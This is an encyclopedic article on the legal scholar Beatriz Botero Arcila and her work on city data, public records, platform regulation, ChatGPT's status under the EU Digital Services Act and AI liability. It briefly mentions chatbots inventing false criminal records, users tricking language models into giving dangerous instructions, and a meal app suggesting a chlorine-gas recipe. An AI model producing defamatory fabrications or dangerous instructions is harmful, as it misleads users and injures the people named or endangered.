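# Beatriz Botero Arcila: legal career and work on data, platforms and AI liability

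## Legal training, academic posts and doctoral research on city data

Beatriz Botero Arcila is a Colombian legal scholar who teaches at Sciences Po Law School in Paris and writes about data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Much of her work concerns data governance, the rules on who may collect, see, share and use data, and for what purpose. More recently she has written on liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and on who should bear it when an AI system causes the harm. Both subjects are closely related to risk regulation, which sets requirements that a company must meet before any harm occurs, such as testing a system and documenting how it works.

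### Education and posts

Botero Arcila earned her first law degree, an LL.B., from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2015 and went to Harvard Law School the same year. She spent 2015–2016 on the LL.M., a master's degree, and stayed for the S.J.D., Harvard's research doctorate in law. As a doctoral student she advised LL.M. students, then taught in their writing workshop. In 2019–2020 she was a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard's research centre on digital technology.

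Sources differ on whether Botero Arcila holds an LL.M. Harvard Law School's profile, *Beatriz Botero Arcila*, last updated in July 2019, lists the LL.M. as "requirements fulfilled, degree waived". Later biographies at the Edgelands Institute and the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) list the degree, while the Policing Project, a policing research centre where she is an affiliated scholar, lists only the LL.B. and the doctorate. The Harvard entry is the most specific, so she most likely did the master's work and went on to the doctorate without taking the degree.

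Harvard's July 2019 profile also dates her S.J.D. to 2021, which must have been a forecast. She was still a candidate when she published *Jump v. Los Angeles* (2020), an essay on scooter data, and the Policing Project confirms that she finished the degree before joining Sciences Po. Both sources are consistent with 2021, though neither gives the year.

By April 2023 the Berkman Klein Center described her as a Faculty Associate. She published *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025) under that title and as Assistant Professor at Sciences Po Law School. She is also a member of the Law and Policy Group of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). In 2024 she held an International Strategy Forum fellowship and won a Future of Privacy Forum award for an article on public records.

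Botero Arcila's early public-law work was about mining. *Local Participation and Mining Conflicts* (2017) examined the policy implications of recent case law of the Colombian Constitutional Court. A 2016 decision of that court had cleared the way for local governments to challenge mining and oil projects. Stratfor's *The Ballot Box Threatens to Undermine Mineral Extraction in Colombia* (2017) described the local referendums that followed, most notably in Cajamarca in March 2017. According to *Mining Popular Consultations*, a critical study of the court's later rulings, judgments of 2018 and 2019 ended the use of such votes on mining. Her doctorate moved away from mining but dealt with the same legal problem of how much a municipality may decide for itself when a company wants to operate on its territory.

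### The dissertation

Botero Arcila's dissertation, *City Power in the Digital Age: The Governance of City Data*, studies how and when cities request and manage the data that platforms collect, along with data that cities produce themselves, to promote local economic development and address the problems that platforms bring. Jerry Frug, the principal supervisor, covered local government law. Mark Tushnet covered administrative and constitutional law, and Duncan Kennedy covered law and economics and social theory. Frug's field had the clearest influence on the dissertation. Botero Arcila begins with what a municipality may demand, through which bodies it acts, and who answers for the result, whereas legal writing on smart cities usually begins with privacy law.

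A biography published by ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology and peace, during her doctoral years lists the cases she studied: Barcelona's data commons, the data-sharing ordinances and agreements between US cities and technology companies, and the planning of Sidewalk Toronto, a sensor-equipped district that a Google affiliate wanted to build. A data commons treats data generated in a city as a shared resource. *A new data deal*, by Monge, Barns and colleagues, describes Barcelona's approach as a turn away from a strong focus on attracting commercial platforms. In each case, Botero Arcila examined how users' privacy, companies' property claims and a city's collective interests conflict, and what compromises different rules make between them.

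Several of her articles cover the same subject and presumably draw on the same research. Besides the scooter essay and the Toronto article, she published *Sharing Data in the Sharing Economy* (2021), a set of policy recommendations for local governments.

### Scooters in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles dispute is the simplest example of the conflict. The city's Department of Transportation (LADOT) required companies to supply a data feed, the Mobility Data Specification, to get a permit to rent out e-scooters. The city received a scooter's location and status shortly after a rider unlocked it, its location again at the end of the trip, and the route within a day. The city also used the system to tell companies about vehicle limits, service areas and street closures.

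LADOT wanted to check that companies obeyed local rules and served poorer neighbourhoods, and to deal with complaints about scooters that blocked pavements. It expected to use the same infrastructure later to manage driverless cars and drones. Jump, then Uber's scooter subsidiary, had a record of every trip, but Uber at first refused to send the data in real time and supplied reports a day late. The city suspended its permit in October 2019, and Uber lost an administrative appeal. The lawyer who heard the appeal was unimpressed by both sides' evidence, because Uber had not shown that the data had ever identified a rider and the city had not explained which problems it could solve only with real-time data. In March 2020 Jump began sending the data in real time and sued.

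The feed carried no names, but it could still threaten riders' privacy because a route can often be traced to a person. The city wanted to regulate a business that used its streets. Jump said that trip data was part of its confidential business records and that the feed amounted to a search of them. It relied on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

Botero Arcila takes the riders' claim seriously but rejects the company's. She argues that no rule of US law makes a collector the owner of data. Copyright does not cover facts, trade secret law guards against unfair taking without granting exclusive rights, and privacy statutes give individuals rights that they cannot sell. A ruling for Jump would therefore have created something close to a new form of property. It would also have deprived cities of a regulatory tool. New York's council, for example,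 drew on data from the companies when it set a minimum payment per trip, after finding that 96 percent of app drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage. Riders would have gained little, since Uber could still use and share their data under a privacy policy that already allowed disclosure to public authorities.

She thinks courts can answer the remaining constitutional question without ruling on ownership. US law allows some "administrative searches", which are inspections without a warrant for purposes other than fighting crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down police inspections of hotel guest registers because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The Court left in place the requirement that hotels keep the registers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that phone location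 records don't lose constitutional protection merely because a phone company holds them.

From these rulings *Jump v. Los Angeles* derives conditions for a lawful data-sharing programme:

- It must serve an important policy goal other than crime control, and ask for no more than that goal reasonably requires.
- The company, and perhaps its users, must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a request for detailed records.
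- Binding rules must fix how, and for what purposes, officials may use the data.

On her reading, neither aggregated data nor data under differential privacy should raise any Fourth Amendment concern. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that nobody can tell whether a given person's record is in the set. A city could also leave detailed records with the company and ask for them only when a particular need arose.

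The Los Angeles programme looked weak by this test. LADOT had published data protection principles, but they did not seem to be binding, and Botero Arcila accepted that a court might find the programme too loosely designed. She wanted any such ruling to be narrow, so that a better programme could follow.

The digital rights group EFF took a harder line, arguing that demands for individual trip data violated the Fourth Amendment and that the Los Angeles feed gave operators no opportunity for neutral review. It could cite a federal ruling against a New York City law that required home-sharing platforms to hand over hosts' names, contact details, financial data and rental histories. The privacy group EPIC reported in *Federal Court* (2019) that the court blocked the law even though the city was regulating an industry and had no particular suspect.

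EFF and Botero Arcila both want neutral review, but they differ on how much protection a company's own claim to the records should add. Later events in New York support her position on that point. A month after the ruling, the city issued subpoenas for data on roughly 20,000 hosts, and Airbnb later agreed to hand over information periodically. Treating the data as the company's records had not kept it from the government. It had, however, forced the city to limit its requests to hosts it had identified as possible offenders. That was a gain for everyone else, and she gives it too little weight in her essay.

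The courts never tested her question about ownership in Los Angeles. The scooter company Lime acquired Jump, which dropped the suit, and the American Civil Liberties Union brought a new one on behalf of riders. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022). The city had won against a rider rather than a company claiming its records as property.

### Sidewalk Toronto

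Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, won a 2017 competition to develop Quayside, a twelve-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. It proposed both to collect the district's data and to design the rules for that data. It planned to put sensors in walls and concrete, and to use digital systems to manage everything from traffic to energy use. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, a corporation owned jointly by the city, the province of Ontario and the federal government. A board runs the corporation, which is not subject to the freedom of information laws that bind those governments.

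Botero Arcila finds the partnership unsurprising because cities depend on taxes from firms and residents who can leave, which leads officials to court companies. Waterfront Toronto also had a statutory mandate to bring in the private sector. In a separate essay, she argues more generally that local government law determines what cities may do and so gives them and their suppliers reasons to adopt some technologies and designs over others.

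Sidewalk Labs said that it would not sell the data, but critics worried at least as much that the company would use data on people's daily lives in the district to refine technology for its wider business. In October 2018, Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent body, later named the Urban Data Trust, to approve or reject every plan to collect or use "urban data" there, including the company's own. Applicants would first have to file an impact assessment.

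Botero Arcila views the idea of a trust more favorably than most of the project's opponents did. Data protection law covers personal data and works mainly through individual rights. Aggregated data can still reveal where people plan to protest or where undocumented migrants spend time, and a trust could have set rules for that data too.

However, citing Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, she argues that the trust did not fit Canadian law. "Urban data" was not a legal category, and a private charter could not override existing statutes. The federal law on commercial data collection generally requires consent, which people cannot meaningfully give when a street sensor collects their data. Ontario's law for municipalities allows collection only if a statute expressly authorises it, if it is for law enforcement, or if it is necessary for a lawfully authorised activity. The trust might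 also have approved a project that the commissioner later found illegal.

In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued, arguing that Waterfront Toronto had no authority to make data policy and had wrongly handed that job to a vendor. The call for proposals had asked the winning partner to help create legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing. Waterfront Toronto replied that the alleged harms were speculative and that every plan still needed the city's approval. No court ruled on the point. Botero Arcila sees some merit in the reply but leans towards the association, because she thinks it a stretch to read power over data policy into a mandate from the early 2000s.

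Sidewalk Labs abandoned the trust in October 2019 and the whole project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Botero Arcila argues that the project failed, and perhaps had to fail, because no suitable legal framework supported it. She makes a good case that the framework was missing, but it is harder to establish that this caused the failure. The company gave another reason, a 2019 poll found 55 percent of Torontonians in favour and 17 percent against, and she concedes that planning the project inside the city government might have made no difference. Her account of responsibility is more convincing. The city kept the final say over most of the plans, yet the mayor could support the project while Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs took the criticism.

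She proposes applying risk regulation to city data. A company would estimate how likely and how serious a harm was, such as someone losing a job because of a third party's use of the data, and then take measures such as limiting sharing. If the harm remained both serious and likely, regulators could ban the practice. Legislatures could give data trusts legal powers. Cities can already use their contracts to require suppliers to collect only the data they need and delete it after use. She adds that officials should have to justify each digital tool and review its performance. She leaves the detailed design to later work, including the hard question of how much risk is acceptable in a public street.

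### Pandemic commentary and the Edgelands Institute

In 2020 Botero Arcila wrote about the same concerns for a wider audience in short pieces that the Berkman Klein Center lists. In February she argued against paying people for their personal data, which fits her doubts about treating data as property. In March, as governments turned to digital tools against Covid-19, she called for privacy and data laws and cautioned that the tools might not work at that stage. In an April article in *Americas Quarterly*, she wrote that location data might help Latin America address the outbreak but also threatened citizens' privacy. By May she had turned to inequality. She wrote that surveillance thrives in unequal societies and that the pandemic would make them more unequal, so the digital economy needed a welfare state as well as rules for technology.

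She also co-founded the Edgelands Institute, which studied these questions in particular cities, and has been its head of research. It launched in April 2021 as a "pop-up" institute to study how the digitisation of security changes the way people live together, with a focus on urban youth. Between 2021 and 2026 it worked in Cúcuta and Medellín in Colombia, and in Geneva, Nairobi and Houston. The Geneva work was closest to her dissertation. *City power in a time of urban digitalized security* (2023), a 94-page project by Jain, Thrall and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, working with Edgelands, examines how far city governments can influence the use of surveillance technology within their borders. The Berkman Klein Center describes the work in the five cities in the past tense but does not mention the institute closing, so the city programme appears to be over, while the institute's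 future is unclear.

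## Public records, social media platforms and ChatGPT

Botero Arcila's work on cities dealt mostly with data that companies wanted to keep to themselves, but her article "Future-Proof Transparency", published in the *Michigan State Law Review*, is about personal information that governments have already made public in their records. Before it was published, the article was one of nine winners of an annual prize for privacy research that lawmakers and regulators can use, given by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit in Washington.

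### Public records and lost friction

Public records, deeds and open data portals often contain personal information, and Botero Arcila accepts that governments have good reasons to publish them. Her summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024) lists political accountability, democratic participation, economic transactions, and the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. She asks whether this openness can continue now that software can infer sensitive facts that are not in any record, or combine scattered records into a profile of almost anyone.

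Suppose a city publishes its ambulance calls so that residents can check response times. Each row gives the date, the street block, the patient's age and the reason for the call, but no name. One row records an overdose by a 34-year-old, which doesn't identify anyone on its own. But the local voter roll is also public, and it lists names, addresses and dates of birth. If sixty adults live on the block and only one is 34, anyone who combines the two tables can link the overdose to a name. A register of professional licences might then show that this person is a nurse. Each office could truthfully say that its own records were anonymous or harmless, even though together they reveal a nurse's medical history. The match might also be wrong, since the patient could have been a visitor, but someone could lose their job over a wrong match as well.

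Botero Arcila compares US and EU law on access to information and argues that when governments kept similar records in filing cabinets, people had a good deal of protection in practice, even though the records were formally public. Few people would go to a public office to read a file, and compiling extensive profiles by hand was practically impossible. This inconvenience protected people, so the law didn't have to, and they lost that protection once the records became easy to read and compile.

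She proposes restoring some of that friction. The law would match the form of publication and the conditions of access to the risk, using both technical and legal measures, rather than treating data as either published or not. In the ambulance example, the city could give ages in ten-year bands and locations by district, so that hundreds of residents would fit each row. It could reserve the exact rows for researchers who identify themselves and promise not to re-identify anyone. The voter roll could allow searches for one name at a time and block bulk downloads.

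Restricting access to detailed records can also hinder legitimate uses. A resident who suspects that ambulances reach poor blocks late needs figures for each block, and a journalist tracing a money launderer combines registers in the same way that can expose a patient. A risk-based rule leaves officials to distinguish these uses from harmful ones, and officials sometimes have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. This looks like the hardest part of the proposal to get right. In her scooter essay, Botero Arcila wanted a neutral decision-maker to review requests for detailed data, and a similar review of refusals would help here.

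The technical tools also protect some people better than others. In a guide included in the Future of Privacy Forum's digest, Claire McKay Bowen and Joshua Snoke point out that a published dataset may protect most people in it but fail those in smaller groups. In the ambulance data, a ten-year age band hides a 34-year-old well but may do little for the only resident over ninety.

Another winning paper that year bears directly on her argument. According to the prize announcement, *This Year's Must-Read Privacy Papers to be Honored at Washington, D.C. Event*, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer personal attributes from text on an unprecedented scale. Anonymising the text first did not prevent this. Earlier Canadian proposals would have banned organisations from re-identifying people, but the Canadian law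 professor Michael Geist (2026) observes that such a ban targets deliberate acts, whereas an AI system may now identify someone from scattered fragments while answering a routine prompt. Klosek, a practising lawyer, advises companies in *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* to treat identifiability as a spectrum of changing risk, which is close to Botero Arcila's objection to the choice between published and unpublished.

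These developments support her account of the problem more than her proposed solution. Friction slows down future users of the register, but it does not affect the copies already on the web, which a chatbot can search for anyone who asks.

### The study for the European Parliament

Social media companies also decide what information reaches the public. In 2023, Botero Arcila and Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar who was also at Sciences Po, wrote *Social Media Platforms and Challenges for Democracy, Rule of Law and Fundamental Rights*, a 151-page study that the European Parliament's civil liberties committee had requested. It examines the risks that the most widely used platforms present. The study covers the governance of online content but not how platforms organise their businesses or handle user data, although much of Botero Arcila's other work is about data.

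The study covers hate speech, disinformation and media pluralism, meaning the public's access to a range of independent sources. Moroianu (2023) connects the three in *Platformele de social media şi provocările la adresa democrației*, a review in a Romanian human rights journal, arguing that people who are marginalized, believe false information or cannot reach relevant sources will not take a real part in public decisions. On this view, the harm extends beyond the person a post insults or misleads to democratic decisions, which then leave some people out.

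Botero Arcila and Griffin assess how far existing EU law and the companies' own practices deal with these risks. The central law is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which mostly leaves other laws to define what content is illegal and regulates what online services must do about it. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These services must undergo independent audits, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health. The duty to reduce risk is particularly important for disinformation, because much of it is lawful and so can't be removed through orders against illegal content. The duty can still apply to the recommendation systems that spread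 it.

In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, the study calls on policymakers to "strengthen accountability and oversight of social media" without cutting people off from its benefits. These aims can conflict, because a platform that is penalized for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones has good reason to delete too much. The study therefore also considers how regulation itself might affect fundamental rights.

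Griffin (2023) took a more critical line in her own article that year, *Rethinking rights in social media governance*. She questions whether human rights should be the main framework for European social media law, because individual rights deal poorly with collective problems. A user can complain if a platform wrongly deletes their post, but it is much less clear who could bring a claim when a platform's design promotes a stereotype to millions of people. The DSA's risk duties partly address this objection because they apply whether or not anyone complains.

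### ChatGPT and the shield for intermediaries

A few months after the study, Botero Arcila (2023) argued in *Is it a Platform?* that large language models combine the problems of earlier AI systems, such as bias and opacity, with those of social media. They produce invented facts in a confident tone, and users can trick them into giving dangerous instructions. They may also make disinformation cheaper to produce, though she noted the counterargument that it was already very cheap. She thought the effects could be vast because OpenAI had reported an estimated 100 million active ChatGPT users in January 2023. She also expected large benefits, for example for medical patients and students, and wanted rules that would preserve them.

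Her essay is about liability for speech, which depends heavily on how the law classifies the service. IAPP's *AI and digital governance* sets out the basic rule, which dates from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now part of the DSA. The rule shields three kinds of intermediary ("mere conduits", caching services and hosting services) from liability for content that other people supply. A chatbot does not fit these categories well because it composes its own answers.

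A false statement about a named person shows the difficulty. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, describes a user who asks which crimes Professor X has been convicted of and gets an invented list. In the EU, OpenAI's position would depend on the label:

- A mere conduit, such as a company that supplies an internet connection, is not liable for what passes through it. But a conduit carries what somebody else sends, and nobody sent this list.
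- A caching service stores other people's information for a short time to speed up delivery. This shield fails for the same reason.
- A hosting service stores what users provide. It is immune as long as it does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly on finding out. OpenAI would then be safe until Professor X complained, and afterwards if it acted quickly. The trouble is that the user provided only the question.
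- An online platform is a host that also spreads its users' content to the public. A private answer to one person hardly fits. A custom GPT, a version of the chatbot that one user sets up for others, comes closer. If its creator had written the accusation into it, OpenAI would be hosting someone else's statement.
- An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. If ChatGPT found the accusation on a web page and linked to it, this label would suit it well. However, the DSA does not say which of the three shields, if any, a search engine gets.

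If no shield applies, national defamation law decides whether OpenAI must answer for the list as its own statement.

Botero Arcila leans towards the hosting category. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) report in *Between search and platform* that she says search engines "don't fit squarely" into any intermediary category but could fall under the EU Court of Justice's broad reading of hosting. She compares ChatGPT, which keeps queries and user information on its servers, to Google's advertising service AdWords. This is a good argument that ChatGPT hosts something, but a weaker one for immunity in the case of Professor X, because an advertiser writes the advertisement, whereas no user wrote the list of crimes.

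In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, she argues that many of the dangers are "risks to the information ecosystem" and that Europe should address them "at the outset, with current content moderation law". That conclusion doesn't depend on how a court would rule on immunity, because complaint procedures, risk assessments and audits would be useful either way. The phrase "at the outset" leaves room for other rules later, and she went on to write about AI liability more generally.

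Lorente and Gardhouse build on her reading but classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, both of which they treat as forms of hosting. They argue that search engines store users' queries to personalise results, and add that EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to make search engines a separate category with the same liability limits as caching services. They also cite the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, according to which a chatbot can act as a search engine when it searches the web and works the results into its answer.

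They also say that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it does not go online, because the model retrieves knowledge from its parameters much as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. This comparison is strained, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches websites, and a model working offline does not search any.

### The Commission's decision and a German court

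ChatGPT's search function had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In February 2026, European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen hoped to finish the designation procedure by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026). The Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine until 31 August. By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports.

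ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for treating it as a hybrid of search engine and platform, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine. OpenAI risks fines of up to 6 percent of its global revenue. The compliance deadline is the end of December 2026 according to PPC Land, but January 2027 according to Pinsent Masons and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It is too early to know how well the duties work for a chatbot.

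The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. It adds that the platform label would have brought the protection that hosts enjoy, which the search label does not clearly offer. Professor X welcomes the lack of clear protection but sees the limited coverage as a problem, because a model that invents crimes without consulting the web may fall outside the duties that should make OpenAI look for such errors.

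The Commission's decision broadly follows what Botero Arcila recommended in 2023 by applying an existing law on content to a new kind of service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) also explored this approach, and recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had set out ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier. In *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, a report on governing AI search, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) thank Botero Arcila for her feedback.

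A German court gave Google less protection for AI-generated statements than it would have had as a host. Publishers sued in Munich over false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. According to London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*, the court treated Google as the publisher of the summaries, even though they linked to supposed sources, and granted an injunction against the most significant of the false statements. Live Science's opinion article *Free speech in the age of AI* explains that the court distinguished systems that merely point to sources, which keep the broad protection of traditional search, from those that synthesise claims into a single authoritative answer, which take on duties of care.

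The ruling is one injunction under German law, and courts in other member states may rule differently. Still, its distinction fits Professor X's case better than the comparison with AdWords does. If ChatGPT only linked to a newspaper that had made the accusation, OpenAI could expect the same protection as a search engine. If ChatGPT invented the convictions, or combined several pages into an accusation that none of them made, OpenAI would have to defend the statement as its own.

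## Who pays when a person supervises an AI system

People supervise many AI systems. A driver watches the road while the car steers, and a recruiter reviews a program's ranking of applicants. By contrast, when ChatGPT invents a criminal record, nobody checks it before the user reads it. In *AI Liability in Europe*, a draft for the We Robot conference of September 2023, Botero Arcila asks who should compensate the victim when a supervised system causes harm. *Computer Law & Security Review* published the finished article a year later.

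*AI liability in Europe* (2024) starts from the limits of risk regulation such as the AI Act, which offers injured people little redress and may give some of those involved too little reason to take care. Botero Arcila therefore assesses the EU's liability proposals using law and economics, the study of how legal rules change behaviour. A standard idea in that field is that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Suppose a carmaker could spend €20 per car to warn drivers earlier, which would prevent injuries costing €100 per car on average. If the carmaker has to pay for injuries, it has a reason to spend the €20. Making the driver pay achieves little if the warning comes too late for anyone to react.

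Another reason for liability rules in the draft comes from *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the American law professor Kaminski. Regulators who weigh risks for society as a whole tend to focus on harms they can count, and may accept a measure that works overall but hurts a minority. A claim for compensation, by contrast, starts from the person harmed.

Botero Arcila was writing about two proposals that the European Commission published in September 2022. The EU has since adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Her draft relies on the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act, which differs from the final law. The draft was unfinished and had only a bracketed note in place of the section on generative AI.

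### Why supervisors get the blame

In a fault-based claim, the victim usually has to prove damage, a breach of a duty of care, and a causal link between the two. Botero Arcila describes three features of AI systems that make this difficult. The systems are opaque, so an outsider rarely knows how one reached its output. They are complex, because many companies contribute parts that interact unpredictably. They are also autonomous, meaning they can produce outputs nobody explicitly programmed. If a self-steering car hits a kerb, the cause might be the design, a software update, another company's map or the driver.

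The driver is by far the easiest party to identify. Botero Arcila cites research showing that US courts tend to hold the person at the controls liable rather than the company behind the system. An expert group advising the European Commission found that national laws in Europe often assume this person is in full control.

Research on human supervision gives reasons to doubt that assumption. People struggle to keep their attention on a monotonous task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and automation makes the task more monotonous. They may also defer to a machine when it is wrong (automation bias), or ignore its good advice after seeing it make a mistake. The legal scholar Ben Green adds that oversight policies often require people to check systems that predict better than they do and use methods they can't follow. Supervision can still work under the right conditions. In one study, US child-welfare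 workers corrected for a fault in a risk score because they could see the underlying records.

Much depends on such conditions in the draft's real cases. In a Los Angeles lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, the injured driver's lawyer said the driver had received less than a second's warning before her car struck a kerb. Tesla pointed out that it had warned against using the feature on city streets in its manual. In 2023, the jury found that Autopilot had not failed and awarded the driver nothing. One juror said Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

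Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in late 2018 and March 2019 after an automated system called MCAS, acting on faulty sensor data, repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, yet it first blamed the pilots. In 2021 it accepted sole liability for the second crash. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so the crashes are evidence about supervision rather than about opaque algorithms. Boeing also paid only after public investigators had examined the flight data, and few people injured by software can count on a similar investigation.

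The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a system closer to what most people mean by AI. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning system to pick out suspicious claims, and the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The system tended to flag people with dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores, but nobody told them why a score was high. The bias became apparent only around 2019.

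However, the person blamed for a mistake may not be the one who pays for it. A pilot or civil servant who makes a mistake at work rarely pays the victim, because the employer is usually liable. The draft opens with the question of whether an HR professional who supervised a discriminatory program should pay. The published abstract replaces this with the more realistic question of whether the professional's employer should. The supervisors most likely to bear a loss themselves are consumers, such as the Tesla driver.

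### The two proposals of 2022

The revised Product Liability Directive, as the Commission proposed it, extended strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. An injured person would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. A product would be defective if it lacked the safety that the public was entitled to expect. Once the claimant had made a plausible case, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court would presume a defect if the manufacturer refused, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption. Compensation would cover death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data. An infringement of a fundamental right, such as discrimination, would not qualify on its own.

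The AI Liability Directive was meant to cover the remaining cases. It would have left fault-based liability to national law but made fault and causation easier to prove, in claims against users as well as developers. If a claim was plausible and a company had already refused to provide evidence about a high-risk system, a court could order the company to disclose it. If the company defied the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. The court could also presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

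Suppose a bank's software automatically refuses a loan, and the records show that its developer used training data that fell short of the AI Act's quality rules. The applicant would have to show that the developer breached the rules, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the refusal caused her damage. She would not have to trace how the bad data led to the refusal, because the developer would have to disprove that link. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, points out that reversing the burden of proof completely would go further, because the applicant would then have nothing to prove.

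### The Gauss car

Botero Arcila tests the proposals on a hypothetical case similar to the Tesla case. A car made by a company called Gauss is driving on autopilot in a part of a European city where this is legal. The autopilot encounters a situation it does not recognise and returns control less than a second before the car hits a kerb, injuring the driver. Gauss had told drivers to be ready to take over at any moment, and it maintains that the software worked correctly.

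The driver sues under the revised Product Liability Directive, so she doesn't need to prove that Gauss was careless. She claims the late handover is itself a defect, because an ordinary driver can't be expected to have a racing driver's reflexes. To support this, she asks the court for the technical documentation, information about the interface, and Gauss's assessment of whether the car meets EU safety rules.

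The court then compares the interface with the rules on human oversight. The draft assumes that rules like those of the AI Act apply to cars, although the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate legislation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and oversight, summarises the Act as requiring that a supervisor be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. A driver with less than a second to act can hardly do any of this.

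If Gauss nevertheless met an official standard, the driver would find it hard to win, because the court would probably use the standard as a guide to what the public may expect. If a mandatory rule had caused the defect, Gauss would have a complete defence.

Botero Arcila writes in the draft that the court would presume causality if Gauss had not met the safety rules. This appears to be a slip, since she explains earlier in the draft that under the proposal the court would presume defectiveness in that situation. The driver would still have to connect the defect to the crash. The driver could probably do so, because the court would separately presume causation if the damage was typical of the defect, and a late handover can be expected to lead to a crash. Gauss could answer that an earlier warning would not have prevented the crash, for example because a tyre had burst.

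Finally, the court looks at the driver's own conduct. If her injuries cost €50,000 and the court holds her 40 percent responsible because she was looking at her phone, Gauss would pay €30,000. Botero Arcila expects courts to reduce compensation in this way rather than deny it entirely, and she approves of the reduction because it gives drivers a reason to stay alert. If the driver did nothing wrong and couldn't react in time, Gauss would owe the full amount.

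The driver has a better chance here than in Los Angeles because the court considers what the interface allowed her to do as well as what the manual told her to do. But her case depends heavily on the bodies that write technical standards. Botero Arcila wants the standards to define each party's role and take training into account, so that a pilot faces stricter requirements than a consumer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also want standards to draw on research into automation bias, and they doubt that making supervisors aware of the bias is enough.

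The German law professor Hacker (2022) would spare the driver most of this inquiry. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, he proposes truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. He calls the contrast between the fault-based directive and the supposedly strict one fictional. The Gauss case supports him, because the driver does not have to prove carelessness but the dispute is still about whether Gauss designed the handover well enough.

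Strict liability also has drawbacks. The draft relies on the economic analysis of Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), who study how liability rules affect producers, users and bystanders. If producers always pay, users have less reason to be careful. In the Gauss case, reducing the award for the driver's own fault would deal with much of this problem. Strict liability might also delay a product that prevents more accidents than it causes, and that risk is harder to rule out.

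### Systems outside the high-risk list

In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's meal-planning app suggested a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas, after customers entered household products as ingredients. Such an app would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. If the gas injured someone in Europe, the victim could seek evidence under the revised Product Liability Directive, which allowed disclosure for any product, but the company might have few useful records because the AI Act's main documentation duties would not apply to it. For harms outside product liability, the AI Liability Directive gave courts no power to order disclosure about such a system.

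Botero Arcila objects that this leaves some victims worse off merely because lawmakers considered a type of system less dangerous. She would let courts order disclosure for any AI system once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If proper documentation doesn't exist, the court could require the company to explain afterwards, as far as possible, how the system works. Hacker similarly argues that the Commission confused risks to society with risks to individuals when it applied the AI Act's categories to liability law. A regulator may give low priority to a system that rarely causes harm, even though it can still injure individuals.

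The case for limiting disclosure is that it costs money, can expose trade secrets, and may force a small company to search for records that no law required it to keep. The Commission rejected more far-reaching changes to the burden of proof because of their cost to developers and users. Botero Arcila's conditions meet part of this concern, since a claimant with only a suspicion would get nothing. The present rule also gives companies a reason not to keep records, since a company without records has nothing to disclose.

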